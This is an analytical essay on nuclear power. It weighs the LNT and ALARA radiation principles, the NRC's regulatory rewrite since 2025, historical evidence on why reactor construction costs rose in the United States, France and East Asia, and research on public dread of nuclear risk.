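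Guerra and Khlaaf, two specialists in the safety of critical systems, defended both LNT and ALARA in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies. They accept that cancer risk at low doses is hard to estimate, but argue that international scientific bodies have weighed the objections for decades and kept LNT because the alternatives lack solid human data at low doses. They also think critics misread ALARA, which requires a company to follow a process of judgement but sets no target dose. That process takes cost into account, so an owner can properly decide that a further reduction is too expensive. If some owners pursue the lowest possible dose anyway, Guerra and Khlaaf would correct how those owners apply ALARA rather than abandon it.

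Their position on LNT is well supported. The executive order had criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics. Yet in July 2026 the NRC concluded that no alternative was ready for regulatory use. It cited an analysis suggesting that a safe threshold, if one exists, would be no higher than 10 millisieverts, a fifth of what American rules allow a worker in a year. The NRC's conclusion is stronger evidence for the model than a routine restatement of its position would be, because the agency reached it after the president had attacked the model.

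Their case for ALARA is weaker. They credit the industry's safety record to the practices now under attack, which may be true of the practices as a whole but not of each one. They also don't explain how to correct owners' behaviour if ALARA itself encourages it. Still, keeping LNT doesn't require unlimited spending. Given the model's risk per sievert and a price per death prevented, a regulator can calculate when a filter costs too much.

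### The American rewriting since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* sets out a timetable of nine months for proposed rules and eighteen for final ones, making the final deadline 23 November 2026. The order also required the agency to decide applications to build and operate new reactors within eighteen months. The order's stated aim is to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Guerra and Khlaaf attribute much of this pressure to AI companies' demand for electricity, and fear that the supposed benefits of AI will distort judgements about acceptable radiation risk.

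Several of the final rules address delay. In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, which it called the first new framework for licensing reactors in decades (NRC, 2026). A final rule published on 3 November sets deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped two of its harsher proposals. One would have limited representation by non-lawyers, and the other would have required arguments on the merits of an objection before a ruling on whether the hearing would consider it.

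Another final rule lets companies reuse, in licence applications, test data and analysis from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments have demonstrated. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies supported the rule, and that supporters generally described the existing process as slow and expensive. The sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of nuclear safety standards. Opponents feared that the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight, especially if some of the data were classified. The NRC replied that it would still do its own reviews. It may struggle to staff them, since one commissioner told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most experienced people.

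The NRC has also moved to narrow the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that Congress established in 1957. Under a rule due to take effect in February 2027 unless it draws significant objections, the panel would focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and no longer regularly review the agency's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports an estimated saving of about $390,000 a year. That is very little money, so the change has to be justified by faster decisions.

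One measure is aimed at the ratchet. Since January 2026 certain NRC regulations have carried an expiry date of 8 January 2027, and some future ones will carry expiry dates too, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026). Officials have to act to keep these rules, whereas previously they had to act to remove them. This could clear out requirements that nobody would write today, but it could also remove useful ones if a shrinking staff doesn't get round to defending them.

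On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", under which companies must take specified precautions as expected doses rise past fixed levels. It planned to finish the rule within months. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. A consultant who supports the change told the Associated Press that the principle had made regulation a "moving target". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same.

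That is true of the standard limits, but the NRC's proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if their doses stayed within multi-year limits. Companies could also apply for higher limits on public doses in particular cases. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees with the NRC about LNT, but he objects that the agency would allow higher exposures "just to save the nuclear industry money" (The Daily Record, *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026).

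The change may not save much. The NRC's draft analysis puts the industry's saving from the whole radiation rule at about $9.5 million a year. American reactors produce roughly 800 terawatt-hours a year, so even if they received all of it, they would save about one cent per megawatt-hour. Wholesale power sells for tens of dollars per megawatt-hour. The estimate leaves out benefits the NRC couldn't quantify, and existing plants may keep their current programmes. Nieh expects the larger effect on new reactors, whose designers would know in advance how much shielding they need. But such a small saving is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA is what makes nuclear power expensive, at least for existing plants.

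A better test will come when companies build under the new rules. If the ratchet thesis is right, similar reactors should need less material and fewer changes during construction, and their overnight cost should fall. Faster licensing wouldn't be enough to confirm the thesis, because saving a year before construction saves little interest. Even a clear fall in cost would be hard to interpret, since the government is also supporting new reactors in other ways and technology companies are promising to buy their power. If costs stay high, supporters of the thesis can say that the supply chains and skills were already gone.

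Any loss of safety would take much longer to detect. A fleet of 100 reactors accumulates 2,000 reactor-years in two decades. If looser rules doubled the rate of core damage from once every 10,000 reactor-years to once every 5,000, the expected number of accidents over that time would rise from 0.2 to 0.4, and the most likely number would still be zero.

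## How much of the rise in nuclear costs regulation explains

A nuclear plant in the United States cost about four times as much to build in the mid-1980s as in the early 1970s, after adjusting for inflation and leaving out interest. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out the figures in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), using data from the energy analyst Charles Komanoff:

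| Plants completed in | Cost per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1971 | $430 (typical) |
| 1978 | $1,020 (typical) |
| 1983–87 (estimated) | $1,725 (median), ranging from $840 to $3,540 |

People who blame regulation for the rise in nuclear costs may mean that safety rules added to the cost, that they were the main cause of the rise, or that the extra money was wasted. Hardly anyone who has studied the figures disputes that the rules added to the cost. It's much less clear that they were the main cause. Whether the money was wasted depends on what the rules achieved, which construction accounts don't record.

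### Regressions on American plants

One of the earliest attempts to find the causes was William Mooz's *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants* (1978), a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It used regressions on the costs of 39 plants to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Costs rose by about $140 per kilowatt each year, or $140 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Building in the Northeast added about $130 per kilowatt, and cooling towers added $90. With experience, costs fell by about 10% each time the number of plants built doubled. Mooz also concluded that the time it took to get a permit and build the plant probably mattered less than people believed.

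Rules became stricter through the 1970s, and over the same years utilities ordered more complicated reactors and ran short of experienced supervisors. The annual increase in costs is what you would expect if regulation were to blame, but a regression can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of the other two changes, because all three grew together.

*Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (Komanoff 1985) gets somewhat further by comparing nuclear plants with coal plants, which employed many of the same trades and faced the same inflation. It reports that a nuclear plant cost 5% more to build than a coal plant of equal capacity in 1971 and 50% more in 1978, even though coal plants had by then added expensive pollution controls. Nuclear plants built in the 1980s cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as coal plants. Nuclear's cheaper fuel could offset a construction cost 20 to 40% higher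 than coal's, but not a gap that large.

Something specific to nuclear power had therefore roughly doubled its cost relative to coal. Komanoff thought the root cause was new and more strictly applied safety requirements, which enlarged projects during construction, together with managers' failure to cope. He was a severe critic of the industry, with no interest in excusing it. In his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation*, he had suggested that regulators tightened the rules as the number of reactors grew, to keep the overall risk of an accident from rising.

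He also complained that hardly anyone had separated the effect of stricter rules from the effect of changing them. This gap is serious because, if most of the cost increase came from changing the rules during construction, regulators could have kept much of the safety for much less money.

### The same rules and very different bills

OTA's chapter comes closer to an experiment by comparing reactors of similar design that the same utility built years apart. Florida Power & Light built two reactors at St. Lucie that were meant to be identical apart from regulatory changes and some improvements in construction management. The second, completed in 1983, cost about 50% more than the first, completed in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its two reactors at Byron to cost about 90% more than a similar pair it had finished a decade earlier at Zion. New rules are the obvious possible explanation for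 these increases, but wages and productivity also changed over those years.

Plants also came to need far more labour to build. A typical plant started in 1967 needed 3.5 hours of manual work per kilowatt of capacity, compared with 21.6 hours for plants due to open between 1982 and 1985. Engineering and other non-manual work rose from 1.3 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980. OTA attributed the growth to more demanding rules and quality requirements, and to how utility managers responded to them.

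The managers' response seems to have mattered a lot. Shoreham, on Long Island, was expected to cost about $3,500 per kilowatt, while Duke Power was building its two McGuire reactors in North Carolina for $840 per kilowatt. The NRC regulated both plants. Komanoff's analysis for OTA found that costs fell by 8 to 10% for each plant site a utility had already developed, so a utility with five earlier sites could expect to pay 30 to 40% less than one building its first. Plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40% more than plants elsewhere, which OTA attributed mainly to higher wages and a shorter building season.

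Local politics may have contributed to the rise in costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that pro-environmental attitudes and policies are associated with higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. It presents this as suggestive evidence that local opposition makes reactors more expensive, and recommends studying larger samples and measuring opposition directly.

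A national rule can't by itself explain a fourfold cost difference between two plants subject to it. Competent builders could avoid the worst increases, but they couldn't build at the old price. Even McGuire, at the bottom of the range, cost nearly twice as much as a typical plant of 1971.

### France and the quarrel over other countries

France looks like a good test, because one state-owned utility, EDF, built standard designs in long series and opponents had few chances to stop construction in court. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler inferred the cost of French reactors largely from EDF's investment spending. He found that the real cost per kilowatt rose substantially as EDF built more units, which he called "negative learning". If he was right, American lawsuits and shifting rules can't fully explain rising costs.

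Two years later France's national audit court, the Cour des Comptes, published official construction costs. The economists Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque redid the analysis with these figures in 2015 and concluded that earlier work had exaggerated the rise in costs. In the official figures, costs rose from about €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the oldest station in the fleet, to €2,060 at Chooz, where EDF introduced its last and largest model of the era. They then fell to €1,370 at Civaux, which used the same model. Costs tended to rise when EDF moved to a larger design and to fall as it repeated one.

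Koomey, Hultman and Grubler distrust those accounts. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), they say that the auditors left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs and cut EDF's reported interest from €23 billion to €13 billion. They put the full cost of the French programme at €106 billion, against the €73 billion in the accounts. The auditors also averaged reactors in pairs, which hides differences within each pair. These are reasonable objections to the total, but leaving out a similar share of every reactor's cost wouldn't change the trend. The omissions would support Grubler's steeper curve only if they fell mostly on later reactors.

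The article they were replying to, *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), criticizes the best-known studies for covering only the United States and France, and just 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. It gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. Outside the United States, it finds much milder cost increases, and even decreases in some countries and periods. It concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

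That conclusion would help people who blame regulation, because if a technology becomes much more expensive in only one country, the cause is presumably something about that country. But Koomey and colleagues say the data don't support the conclusion. Without the small demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s, South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs appear to fall. The Korean figures came from the country's own nuclear utility, and nobody had independently audited them. The critics also complained that the full dataset was unpublished.

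Lovering and Nordhaus work for the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group in California, whose publicity made stronger claims than the paper. The institute's *Not Dead Yet* describes costs in France, Germany, Canada, Japan and India as "fairly stable—and low". Koomey and colleagues saw increases in West Germany, Canada and India in the same graphs. Some of this disagreement is about wording, since a modest increase can seem stable compared with the American one.

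The dispute over whether to include interest has more substance. Koomey and colleagues say there is no economic basis for comparing reactors on overnight cost, because real owners pay interest and reactors take years to build. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip had said in their original paper that overnight cost isolates the cost intrinsic to the technology from interest rates and delays, and they defended the measure in a 2017 reply, *Apples and oranges*. Both sides are right for different purposes, since overnight cost shows whether plants came to need more labour and materials, while an investor needs to know the total cost, including interest.

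Including interest would make nuclear power's cost record look worse, as Koomey and colleagues say. But it would also make regulation look more important, because one of the main complaints against regulators is that they caused delay, which adds interest. The critics acknowledge this for Three Mile Island, which they say raised costs through new requirements, longer construction and the financing that went with it.

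### One building, measured closely

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the most detailed attempt to separate the causes, in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Using the overnight costs of 107 American plants, they found that cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They then looked separately at the four most widely built standard designs, in case a changing mix of reactors had hidden savings from experience. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

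Rules, wages and designs changed while capacity grew, so a curve of cost against capacity includes the effects of all those changes and doesn't show that experience made builders worse. Mooz controlled for the date and found that experience lowered costs. Costs could still have risen with capacity if learning saved some money and everything else added much more.

The group then examined a Westinghouse reactor model that stayed the same between 1976 and 1987, using Department of Energy estimates that divide a plant's cost into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, made up 72% of the cost increase over that period. The rest came from the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

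Eash-Gates and colleagues summarise the explanation for rising costs given in the Department of Energy's database in 1988. It lists a proliferation of safety rules and codes, designers' reactions to them, and rework as requirements changed. It also lists engineers who weren't far enough ahead of the construction crews, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low morale. Much of that list can be traced to regulation, but the database doesn't give the cost of each item.

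To get numbers, the researchers studied the containment building, whose shape and materials they could take from design drawings. They considered only its direct costs, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The design stayed the same until 1987, and costs rose during that period mainly because crews installed less material per hour. Productivity fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, compared with 14% across the whole construction industry. The sharpest drop in nuclear construction came between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island.

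About 80% of the rise came after 1987 and reflects a new design, the AP1000 reactor used at Vogtle. It can cool itself in an emergency by natural air flow, which requires a gap between the steel shell and the concrete around it. The steel therefore has to stand without support from the concrete, and it is five times as thick as in 1987. Cheaper steel and faster installation offset only part of the extra cost.

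Finally, the researchers used patents, journal articles and construction records to assign each change to a broader cause. About 30% of the increase came from research and development, including the new design, and about another 30% from safety staff and procedures interrupting work on site. The remaining 40% or so came mostly from a decline in workers' performance that no regulation directly required. In a survey at six plants, manual workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours. A lack of materials or tools accounted for 27% of that lost time, or about a fifth of all scheduled hours.

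The researchers conclude that safety requirements explain about a third of the rise in the containment building's direct costs. That share is probably too low for the building, because safety was one aim of its new design and rules may also have indirectly hurt morale and productivity. But the figure doesn't apply to a whole plant. The building accounted for only 3 to 4% of plant costs in 1976 and 1987, and the calculation leaves out indirect costs, which caused most of the increase elsewhere. Safety rules could account for much more than a third of those indirect costs, or for less.

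### Orders cancelled before Three Mile Island

Ted Nordhaus gives a simpler account in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. He writes that after the accident, delays grew and costs rose sharply for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, so the country stopped building them.

American nuclear power was already declining before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. About 40% of all American reactor cancellations came before that year, as Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, and new orders had almost stopped. This is strong evidence against blaming the accident, but weaker evidence against blaming regulation, which had been tightening for years and could have caused the earlier decline. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the government must review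 each reactor's environmental effects thoroughly, and the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 led to further rules.

Weak demand for electricity is a more serious rival explanation. American consumption grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to OTA. A utility that expected the old rate to continue would plan to double its supply in ten years, but at the new rate it would need only 29% more. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than their highest demand, but by Koomey and Hultman's figures, the national surplus reached 35% in 1975 and stayed between 30% and 41% until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity had no reason to order a plant of any kind.

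But low demand should have hurt coal plants as well. Utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, more than twice as many as coal units, and in the early 1980s they were still planning many more new coal plants than nuclear ones. OTA says the biggest reason for this difference was rising nuclear costs, followed by longer construction times. So although weak demand explains why utilities wanted fewer power stations, relative cost helps explain why so few of the ones they still wanted were nuclear.

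Interest rates, which peaked at about 20% around 1980, affected nuclear plants most because they cost so much before they earn anything. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite figures that put interest at about 65% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with about 35% a decade earlier. Inflation accounted for part of that. In an OTA example, a plant that takes twelve years to build, with 7% inflation and 12% interest, costs 233% more than its overnight cost in nominal dollars, but only 48% more in constant dollars.

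High interest rates and slow construction also made each other's effect on costs worse. If a utility borrows the cost of a plant in equal yearly instalments and builds it in six years at 6% interest, financing adds 16% to the overnight cost. Stretching construction to ten years raises this to 32%, doubling the interest rate instead raises it to 35%, and doing both raises it to 75%. The slower schedule and the higher rate would each add less than 20 percentage points alone, but together they add 59. About 24 of those points arise only because both happened, so nobody can say how much of that portion is due to regulators and how much to the central bank. Any claim that regulation caused an exact percentage of the rise has the same problem.

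The industry also made mistakes. Koomey and Hultman say that many projects began construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Utilities had rushed to build ever larger reactors, expecting size to make them cheaper, before they had learned much from the smaller ones. *Power plant economy of scale and cost trends* reports that nuclear units finished before Three Mile Island showed no economies of scale.

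In 1978 Congress passed a law that opened electricity generation to independent companies. Under the old system, a utility could usually pass the cost of an expensive reactor on to its customers. Koomey and Hultman quote former NRC commissioner Peter Bradford, who argued that competitive markets stopped nuclear construction because investors had to bear the risk of overruns and cancellations. The law may help explain why reactor orders didn't recover, though it came too late to explain their fall in the mid-1970s.

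### Vogtle and the reactors of East Asia

Vogtle 3 and 4 cost about $35 billion for roughly 2,200 megawatts, or about $15,700 per kilowatt including financing, according to the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. The original estimate was $14 billion. In South Carolina, the owners of the VC Summer project abandoned two half-built reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Neither project suffered nearly as much from changing rules as projects in the 1970s did. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites a Department of Energy report that found components at Vogtle failing 40 to 80% of their tests at various points in construction. He says this happened because construction began before the design was complete, suppliers had forgotten how to meet nuclear standards, and the project had to train about 30,000 workers who had never built a reactor. Quality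 rules made each failure more expensive by requiring documentation and rework. But most of the failures came from inexperience, and an owner would presumably want to find a bad weld even if the law didn't require it.

Building the same design again may not lower costs soon. Many supporters expected the next AP1000 to cost up to 30% less than Vogtle. According to an essay in Breakthrough Journal, which strongly favours nuclear power, the large utilities Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority now expect it to cost more.

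China shows that modern reactors can be much cheaper. Shangwei Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025 that Chinese construction costs fell by about half during the 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. China has also completed AP1000s, at costs that Western countries are unlikely to match, according to the Breakthrough Journal essay. The first ones opened years late, so even China had trouble with an unfamiliar design. If the same model costs far less in one country than in another, something besides the basic design must explain the difference, such as wages, suppliers, cheap state loans or the way regulators enforce the rules.

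South Korea and China each built a few designs many times. China completed seven reactors of one model, the CPR-1000, in a single year, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet*. Eash-Gates and colleagues mention reports of shorter construction times in China, Japan and South Korea where one engineering company led several projects, but they warn that independently verified cost data from these countries are largely missing.

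Another reason to be careful with the Korean example is that in 2012 and 2013, Korean authorities discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. Some of the savings may have come from skipping checks that American builders paid for, though the forgeries don't prove that Korean reactors were cheap because their makers cheated.

East Asia's experience only partly supports the claim that regulation made Western reactors expensive. Stable requirements probably helped keep costs down there, since a company can't repeat a design that regulators keep changing. But steady orders and experienced crews helped too, and no country has yet combined American wages and interest rates with Korean regulation, so the effect of regulation is hard to separate from the rest.

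### Cheap gas, more lightly regulated

American nuclear output has barely changed since 2000, while electricity from natural gas has more than tripled. Pielke thinks one big reason is that federal rules treat the two fuels differently. A new gas plant cost $898 per kilowatt in 2023, about a twentieth of Vogtle's cost, and can be running two or three years after the decision to build. Its weakness is the cost of fuel, which was about $13 per megawatt-hour at 2020's average gas price and $44 at 2022's.

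The differences he describes are real. The NRC charges reactor companies for its work, so an application for a combined licence costs $50 million to $100 million in fees, while a developer seeking a federal gas certificate pays only thousands of dollars. A reactor's environmental review typically takes three to five years, compared with 12 to 18 months for gas. The NRC can also order design changes to a half-built reactor, a power no federal agency has over gas plants. Lovering and colleagues found that reactors that were under construction at the time of Three Mile Island and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Pielke blames this mainly on design changes ordered by the NRC.

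His estimate of the cost of waiting is much too high, though. He says each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, which is 7% interest on the full $10 billion. But a company still waiting for its licence hasn't borrowed $10 billion. If it has spent $300 million on design and licensing, a year's interest at 7% is $21 million. He uses the same method to conclude that three more years of environmental review add about $1,000 per kilowatt, so that figure is inflated too.

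Pielke also cites a 2010 NRC staff study estimating that quality-assurance rules add 15 to 25% to construction costs, compared with an approach based more closely on risk. If the higher figure applied to everything spent at Vogtle, the plant would have cost $28 billion without those rules instead of $35 billion. That is about $12,600 per kilowatt, still 14 times as much as the gas plant. Nuclear plants can cost somewhat more to build and still compete, because their fuel is cheap and they run almost all the time. But the example suggests that easing these rules would leave most of the difference.

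Treating reactors and gas plants differently isn't necessarily unfair, either. As Pielke says, a reactor leaves long-lived waste and requires evacuation planning, and a gas plant does neither. He would have a stronger complaint about the carbon dioxide that gas plants release, since no federal tax makes their owners pay for the harm it does. Cheap gas also can't explain the original collapse in orders, because gas became abundant only in the late 2000s, some thirty years later. It better explains why the American revival of that decade produced just two reactors.

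### Whether the money was wasted

In the early 1980s, the structural steel supports required in nuclear plants cost two to three times as much as supports made of the same quality steel in ordinary buildings. Nuclear projects could use the ordinary kind until 1975, and quality-control procedures accounted for virtually the whole price difference, according to OTA. The extra spending was wasteful if the ordinary supports were reliable enough, but the price difference doesn't show whether they were.

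Koomey and Hultman accept that regulators may have gone too far in some cases after Three Mile Island, but they think some tightening was clearly justified. They add that part of the cost increase may have paid for necessary safety improvements over earlier plants. If so, the low prices of the early 1970s aren't a fair standard for judging later ones.

Suppose a rule adds $100 million to the cost of a reactor and lowers the yearly chance of core damage from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 40 years, it would cut the chance of an accident by about 0.4 percentage points. Ignoring the time value of money, the rule is worth its cost only if the accident would cost more than $25 billion. OTA estimated in 1984 that an accident that merely disabled a plant would cost its owner at least several billion dollars, probably less than $25 billion even after inflation. The Japanese government expects Fukushima,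 where containment failed, to cost well over $100 billion. Whether the rule is worth $100 million could therefore depend on whether the reactor's containment would hold in an accident.

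## Why people fear nuclear power more than its death toll suggests

In 2013 a small group of Americans rated nuclear power riskier than smoking, which kills nearly half a million Americans a year. Of the 30 activities and technologies they rated, only handguns scored higher. Many psychologists who study risk think that ordinary people mean more by "risk" than the number of deaths, though people who blame the price of reactors on public fear tend to see such ratings as mistaken.

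### From accident statistics to questionnaires

The research began in 1969, when Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked in *Science* how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits of a technology. He assumed that society had already found a tolerable balance by trial and error, so he could infer what people accept from accident statistics. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying and hunting, and compared them with a rough dollar value of the benefits.

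Starr concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones with the same benefit. He also thought acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He judged reactors against conventional power, to which he attributed about four deaths a year per 1,000 megawatts.

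But a family living downwind of a coal plant may never have had a choice about the smoke, so their exposure doesn't show that they accept it. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975), a commentary on Starr's work, mentions psychometric surveys as another way to find out whether people accept a risk. In these surveys, researchers ask people to put numbers on their attitudes.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the best-known study in 1978. They asked members of the League of Women Voters (a civic group) in Oregon and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies. Some participants scored the risks and others the benefits, and then everyone said whether each activity or technology was safe enough. In half of these judgments, participants wanted it made safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with.

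### Nine ratings and two factors

The participants also rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how voluntary it was and how many people it could kill at once. Thirty-five years later, two psychologists at Columbia University repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online and found that people still put the hazards in much the same order of risk (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*).

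The average ratings form a grid of 30 hazards by nine scales. Some scales nearly repeat one another, because hazards that seem uncontrollable also tend to seem catastrophic. Factor analysis replaces the nine scales with a few composite scores, called factors, which preserve as much as possible of the differences between hazards. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and the square of the loading is the share of the scale's variation that the factor captures. In 2013, dread had a loading of 0.90 on one factor, which therefore captured 81% of the variation in dread ratings.

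Two factors, which researchers call unknown risk and dread risk, captured 84% of the variation across all nine scales. A third would have added only 6%. In the table, 7 always means the most of a quality, so two of the original scales are reversed.

| Quality | Nuclear power | Average of 30 hazards | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
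| Delayed harm | 4.39 | 3.59 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.40 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 5.81 | 3.68 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 4.27 | 2.67 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Kills many at once | 5.97 | 3.19 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.84 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 5.71 | 4.16 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

People rated nuclear power the most involuntary, least controllable, newest, most dreaded and most likely to be fatal of the 30 hazards. Commercial aviation scored slightly higher for killing many people at once (6.00) and almost as high for the likelihood of fatal consequences, yet its overall risk score was 34, compared with 64 for nuclear power. The prospect of many deaths in one accident therefore can't fully explain the fear. Passengers choose to fly, and air travel has been part of ordinary life for longer.

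In 1978 nuclear power stood far from the other hazards on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth on unknown risk but was still highly dreaded, so familiarity may have removed much of the mystery but not the dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples were too small for a firm comparison. People also rated nuclear power as slightly less catastrophic than before, which they tentatively link to the time since Chernobyl. That explanation is odd because the original study came eight years before Chernobyl and theirs came two years after Fukushima.

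Experts and the public rank hazards differently. In Slovic's review *Perception of risk* (1987), members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and a panel of risk experts ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them seventh. *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that most radiation specialists likewise rate nuclear power and its waste as less risky than the public does, and medical X-rays and household radon as more risky.

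The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Lay people gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list when Slovic and his colleagues asked them to estimate deaths in an ordinary year. But many expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in an especially disastrous year. They were afraid of an accident that hadn't happened, so annual statistics couldn't reassure them.

### Why one accident can matter so much

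Slovic argued that an accident's effect on the public depends partly on its signal value, meaning what it suggests about future accidents. A train crash that kills dozens of people may change few minds, because people already know roughly how often trains crash. A reactor accident that kills nobody can be much more alarming if it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the reactor.

It can be sensible to fear nuclear power more than its death toll suggests. Suppose someone is 90% confident in an industry's claim that a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years, and gives a 10% chance to a pessimist's figure of once in 1,000. After 500 reactor-years, one core has melted. That is about twelve times as likely if the pessimist is right, so the probability they give the pessimist's figure should rise from 10% to about 58%. The rate of meltdowns they expect then quadruples, whether or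 not anyone died.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why hazards that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic effects. In this account, journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours pass on news of a hazard, and each may strengthen or weaken the message. People then act on it by suing, selling their houses or demanding new rules. The effects can spread beyond the original victims, from one plant to the company that owns it and eventually to every company with a reactor.

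The process can also reduce attention to a risk. Radon, for example, gets much less attention than experts think it deserves because it is natural and invisible, and there is no company to blame for it.

The framework describes Three Mile Island well, but it makes few predictions that could be proved wrong. Whatever the public does, an analyst can say afterwards that society amplified or weakened the risk. The metaphor also assumes that the experts' estimate is the true signal, although the accuracy of that estimate is often in dispute.

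### How much the averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued for years that psychometric studies explain much less than their maps of hazards suggest. His main objection was that averaging many people's ratings largely cancels out individual differences, so the averages fit a tidy pattern even if the individual ratings don't.

Suppose dread ratings account for 20% of the variation in how risky individual people consider hazards, and the other 80% is personal. Averaging the answers of 75 people shrinks the personal variation to a seventy-fifth of its size, so dread now accounts for about 95% of the variation in the averages, though still only 20% among individuals. Sjöberg estimated that the standard scales explain around a fifth of the variation among individuals. He found that he could explain more by asking whether a technology seemed unnatural or immoral.

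Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averages hide variation and probably make people's judgments look more consistent than they are. Their participants' agreement about which hazards people dread was only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

It's also nearly circular to say that people fear nuclear power because they dread it. The ratings for consent, control and catastrophe are more informative, but their effects are hard to separate. When the two psychologists put all nine scales into one regression, dread no longer clearly predicted perceived risk. Newer and less voluntary hazards still seemed riskier, and, strangely, so did hazards that people could control. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, such estimates are fragile. The surveys are good evidence of how the public as a whole sees nuclear power, but much weaker evidence of why any particular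 person fears it.

### The same power source without its name

Experiments can help identify the causes of this fear. In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply that would cut carbon emissions. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, participants had to meet the country's entire 2050 demand while halving the electricity sector's emissions. They could use wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, and coal with or without carbon capture.

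*Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, by Dove and Clark, describes a study in which people chose how much power to get from different technologies. Half of the participants saw the technologies' names, and the other half saw only their characteristics. Everyone saw the same risk figures, including the number of deaths in each technology's worst accident. People who saw the names chose 6.6 percentage points less nuclear power. The researchers concluded that dread led people to choose 40% less nuclear generation than they otherwise would have.

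The 6.6-point fall is easier to trust than the 40% figure. It amounts to 40% only if people who didn't see the names gave nuclear power about 16.5% of the supply. Pacific Standard reports that they gave it more than 25%, in which case the fall would be closer to a quarter.

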